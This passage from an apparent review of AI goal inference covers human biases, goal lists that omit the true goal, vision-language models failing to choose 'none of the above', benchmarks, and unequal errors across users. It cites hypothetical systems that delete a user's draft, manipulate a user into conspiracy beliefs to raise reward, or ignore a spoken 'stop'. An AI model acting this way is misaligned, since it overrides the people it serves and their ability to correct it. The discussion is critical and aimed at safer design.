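Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to use weaker assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to identify the person's goals, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome also plans consistently. They therefore added one of two assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

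Researchers trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned routes, then inferred the people's goals from the routes. Learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors far outweighed this benefit, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of people did better.

A badly wrong model can still do harm. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that assumes people overvalue short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

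However, a bias can make behaviour more informative if the agent knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so the agent can't infer the preference from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, which lets the agent infer their preference.

An agent can also learn from seeing the same person in different circumstances. Suppose putting the biscuit tin in a cupboard removes the temptation without making biscuits much harder to get. A person who prefers biscuits will still choose them 73% of the time, but one who was giving in to temptation will now choose them only 27% of the time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that combining several environments can reduce ambiguity.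 They don't expect anyone to eliminate it, or to build a fully accurate model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, except perhaps in very narrow areas.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a different kind of evidence, namely how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob is acting very confidently. Alice stays in, which fits two exactly opposite goals. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want Bob to win and trust his confidence. Someone who could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner could tell which goal she had, but they would first have to know what each part of that reasoning stood for. An outside observer could instead wait for a game in which Alice knows what Bob is holding.

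Assumptions can be useful even if they are only roughly right. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from behaviour. In the largest published application they know of, researchers inferred what Google Maps users care about from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. In another study, of people reading serialised fiction, researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets a value of zero. Fixing this value let them separate enjoyment of the current chapter from hopes for the next one.

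Rawat and Rust emphasise that the assumptions remain hard to check. A self-driving car that learns from city drivers could mistake their response to city traffic for a preference and then drive badly in the countryside. Successful predictions in familiar conditions don't show that the agent has found the right goal, since every row of the biscuit table would predict behaviour in those conditions equally well.

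### When the right goal is missing

An agent can also become certain of a wrong goal because the right one isn't on its list. Suppose a person wants the jug, but the robot considers only the three cups. The tumbler is the cup nearest the jug, so each time the person looks or points at the jug, the cue fits the tumbler slightly better than the other cups, though it fits all three badly. In this example, the cues are independent, and each has a likelihood of 0.02 for the tumbler, 0.01 for the mug, 0.01 for the teacup and 0.5 for the jug. The last column shows the result if the list included the jug with a prior of only 1%.

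| Cues | Belief in the tumbler, with only cups listed | Belief in the jug, if listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.94 | over 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |

If the robot's list of possible goals contains only cups and the user wants something else, more evidence only makes the robot more confident in a wrong answer. The entropy of its estimate falls towards zero, so if it asks questions only when entropy is high, it would not ask the user what they want.

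#### Noticing that nothing fits

The warning sign in this example is that even the best candidate explains the cues badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that looks for this sign. In one example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot doesn't represent distance from the table as something a person might care about.

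The robot estimates β along with the person's preferences. If some set of preferences explains the push well, the estimate of β is high and the robot learns from the push. If none does, β is low for all of them and the robot changes its behaviour less. Dragan (2018) reports in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that an earlier version of this method reduced unintended learning when people worked with a real robot arm.

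A low β may only mean that the person pushed clumsily. Conversely, Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot may explain a push fairly well with the wrong preference and treat the mismatch as noise. This mistake becomes more likely as the robot considers more possible preferences, and only more varied input from the person can expose it. The paper's experiments covered arm movements with few possible preferences.

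#### Adding "none of these"

A designer could add "something else" to the list, but Bayes' rule then requires a likelihood for each cue under that option, so the designer has to guess how people behave when they want something that nobody has thought of. Suppose "something else" has a prior of 0.1 and each cup has 0.3. After five cues, the probability of "something else" is 97% if the designer sets its likelihood at 0.05 per cue, but only 1% if the designer sets it at 0.01.

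A VLM doesn't need this number, but it may fail to use the option. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos. The table gives results, in percentages, for EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person video.

| Model | Right, when the answer was listed | Chose "none of the above" when it was missing | Noticed without that option |
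|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 60.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 31.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 74.6 | 21.0 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 79.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

InternVL3 was the most accurate model when the right answer was among the options and the worst at choosing "none of the above" when it wasn't. On another set of videos, giving models more frames raised their ordinary accuracy but made them less likely to notice when the right answer was missing. When asked to check each option step by step, Qwen3-VL chose "none of the above" 48% of the time instead of 17%, but its average reply grew from 8 tokens to over 1,000. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

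*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found that models chose "none of the above" more often when it was correct than when it wasn't, so they could detect to some extent that the right answer was missing. But it warns that implausible wrong options make models look better at this than they are. This matters in a kitchen, where the wrong options are often very plausible.

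#### Letting the agent propose goals

Most research on goal recognition assumes a closed list of goals, as *GRAIL* (2026) acknowledges about its own method. An alternative is to generate candidate goals as evidence arrives. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models how people do this in a game where they watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. Its program proposes words from common letter combinations, then uses inverse planning to keep those that explain the moves. It was about as accurate as a program that compared hundreds of words exactly, and used far less computation. Like people, it guessed the wrong words when early letters were misleading.

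Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, infer what a person wants to cook from their words and actions. If someone asks for "a quick Italian dinner" and boils water, a language model proposes dishes such as pasta and rice, then adds and removes dishes as the person says and does more. The system made fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions, and fewer than GOOD, which tracks open-ended goals through conversation alone.

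Open-ended lists make a missing goal less likely and easier to add later, but an agent can still be confident in the wrong goal. The cooking robot asks questions when its belief is spread over several listed dishes. If it strongly favours one pasta dish while the person is making soup, it won't ask.

### Goals that are not settled yet

When an agent considers tea and coffee equally likely, the person may have already chosen one without telling the agent, or may just want something warm. If they just want something warm, asking "tea or coffee?" prompts them to form a preference rather than revealing an existing one, and may keep them from thinking of hot chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values, so a direct answer doesn't always reflect a fixed preference.

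People also discover what they like through experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that they like thrillers best. The paper examines what an observer can infer about the person's preferences from their choices alone, under two models of how the person learns.

In one model, a person's choices become, on average, almost as good as always choosing their favourite. An observer can then find the favourite by predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one, with a total error at most slightly larger than the person's own. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee learning how much the person likes the other options. For example, someone who settles on thrillers gives little evidence of whether they find comedies acceptable or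 unbearable, which matters when no thrillers are available.

In the other model, the person keeps choosing according to the Boltzmann rule as they learn more about what they like. An observer who knows β can then infer the strength of each preference from how often the person makes each choice. The observer learns more in this model because it rests on a stronger assumption about the person.

#### When the agent changes the goal

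The agent's own suggestions can also affect what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first recommendation scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences, so three recommendations total +100. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each step, will therefore choose to change him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps.

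Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he could have moved on. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that people might object to or made the system so cautious that it could do nothing in many situations.

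Even if the system could predict perfectly what Bob wants now and what he would want later, someone would still have to decide which of the two it should serve.

#### What a recorded goal is worth

An agent that stores "wants tea" as a fact loses the record of how it reached that conclusion. Suppose a robot offers tea each morning, and the person accepts 90% of the time if they prefer tea and 60% of the time, out of politeness, if they prefer coffee. Starting from even odds, three acceptances should raise the probability that they prefer tea to 0.77. If the robot wrongly assumes that someone who prefers coffee would accept only 10% of the time, the same three acceptances raise its estimate to 0.999.

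The record should therefore include a date and whether the person stated the goal, the agent inferred it or the person merely accepted a suggestion. The agent should also lower its confidence over time. Even with these precautions, the agent can't tell whether a person who now likes tea would have come to like it without being offered it for three months.

### What the tests count as right

Researchers need a right answer to score an agent, and each way of getting one leaves something out.

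| Source of the right answer | Example | What the score doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| A script | WAGIBench's smart-glasses recordings | Whether wearers would want this help on an ordinary day |
| A simulated person | The CLIPS test problems | How well the agent helps people who plan differently |
| Agreement among annotators | The test of ambiguous instructions in indoor scenes | Requests that reasonable people interpret differently |
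| A language-model judge | Most of the tests of GOOD | Whether the user would agree with the judge |

People in scripts and simulations have definite goals unless the researchers write them otherwise. They don't ask for "something warm" without knowing what they want, change their minds because of a suggestion, or regret getting what they asked for. Removing disputed examples makes scores more reliable but less realistic, because it removes cases where the goal is unclear.

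A simulation can also share the agent's assumptions, as in the tests of CLIPS and of the search robot that combined speech and pointing. High scores then show that the inference works when those assumptions hold, but give little evidence of whether they do.

Using human judges doesn't automatically solve the problem. Ma and colleagues had people evaluate GOOD through online forms, with fewer user profiles and scoring criteria to save time and money. Someone who reads a profile can judge whether a shopping list suits it, but only the person who eats the food can find out that they wanted something else.

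Many tests also don't show whether an agent can infer a goal in time to help, because the agent names the goal only once, at a chosen moment. MindZero notes that a real helper has to infer the goal at every step. If it waits too long, there is little left to help with, and if it commits early to the wrong goal, it can waste more effort than it saves. MindZero therefore also measures how much faster a simulated person finishes with help.

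More realistic tests could let people pursue their own goals, ask them afterwards what they wanted, and record what they undid or corrected. Their answers would be imperfect too, because people forget and rationalise. But such tests could reveal unwanted help that would be scored as correct in a scripted test.

### Inference can work less well for some people

An average score can hide errors that fall mostly on a few users. Speech recognisers tend to make more mistakes with accents and speech impairments that are rare in their training data. These mistakes also distort an agent's confidence.

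Suppose a recogniser can tell "mug" from "jug" 95% of the time for most people but only 60% of the time for one user. The robot assumes 95% accuracy for everyone. If both objects were equally likely beforehand and the robot hears "jug", it gives the jug a probability of 0.95, when for this user it should be 0.60. The robot then asks, "The jug?" and hears "yes". If it mishears this user's answers just as often, the probability should now be 0.69, but the robot calculates 0.997. Asking more questions by voice makes the robot more certain but does little to protect this user from getting the wrong object. A button, a touchscreen or a recogniser adapted to the user's speech would help more.

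Pointing and gaze raise similar problems. The search robot's pointing cone is of little use to someone who can't raise an arm. It would also miss people who point with their lips or chin, as is common in some cultures. An eye tracker may have trouble with someone whose eyes don't align, and people differ in how much eye contact they find polite or comfortable.

Such differences can affect the inferred intention as well as the object. The Directions Robot's hand-written rule would rate someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact as likely to leave, even if they were waiting for an answer. A robot that estimates β may treat a tremor as a sign that the person's movements are weak evidence of their goal.

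Designers' ideas of reasonable behaviour may not be universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. If an agent uses one group's assumptions to choose between explanations, better sensors won't make its conclusions fit the other group.

Small studies are unlikely to find these problems. If a method fails for 5% of people, a random sample of six has a 74% chance of including none of them. Six people tested the system that combined gaze with phrases such as "this one", and five tested the blimp that responds to pushes and speech. A sample of 60 would have only a 5% chance of missing everyone for whom the method fails, but it would include only about three of them, too few to measure how badly the method works for them.

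### Staying open to correction

An agent that is confident of the wrong goal may ignore a correction. Suppose the person says "stop" as the robot reaches for the tumbler, which it is 99.8% sure they want because the jug isn't on its list. Suppose also that it expects to hear "stop" 5% of the time when it is right, because of recognition errors and changes of mind, and 95% of the time when it is wrong. Bayes' rule then lowers its confidence only to 96%, and if it acts on that belief, it keeps reaching for the tumbler.

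This is a reason to treat "stop" as a command as well as evidence. The robot should halt regardless of what it believes the person wants, then work out why they objected. If the person stopped it by mistake, they lose a few seconds, but a robot that ignores a justified objection may do something irreversible.

The same reasoning applies before the agent acts. Bansal and colleagues argue that users need to be able to check how an agent has understood their goals and correct it before it does anything irrevocable. Designers can support this by limiting the agent's confidence. If they find that 10% of requests are for something outside the agent's list, it should never behave as if it were more than 90% sure. With a loss of 5 for an error, as in the earlier example, a question that settled what the user wanted would then be worth at least 0.6. At 99.8% confidence, the robot would value the same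 question at only 0.012.

Confirming a goal once may not be enough. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes CASPER, a system that infers which skill and object a person has in mind while they steer a robot. Once the person confirms the guess, the robot carries out the whole skill automatically. The paper criticises CASPER for not sharing control throughout the interaction and for committing to a single possibility, which leaves the person less room to correct a wrong guess they notice halfway through.

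The argument against asking about every request is that help has to save people effort. Suppose a robot is right about 95 of 100 requests, and the only harm from each mistake is a lost reward of 1. If each question reduces the reward by 0.1, asking every time loses 10 in total to prevent a loss of 5, so the person would be better off with the mistakes. An agent can often avoid this trade-off by acting without asking, but slowly enough for the person to object.

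A deeper objection is that people sometimes give instructions that work against their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an argument that a robot serving someone's preferences shouldn't blindly obey that person when they are irrational. They add that this has a "darker side", because such a robot would take control away from an irrational person. The robot would also have to be right about what the person wants, and the biscuit table shows how easily the same behaviour can look like a preference or a lapse.

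For everyday help, that uncertainty is a reason to let the person overrule the agent, but it doesn't always settle which of their instructions the agent should follow. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her new request could be a correction or exactly what she asked the assistant to refuse.
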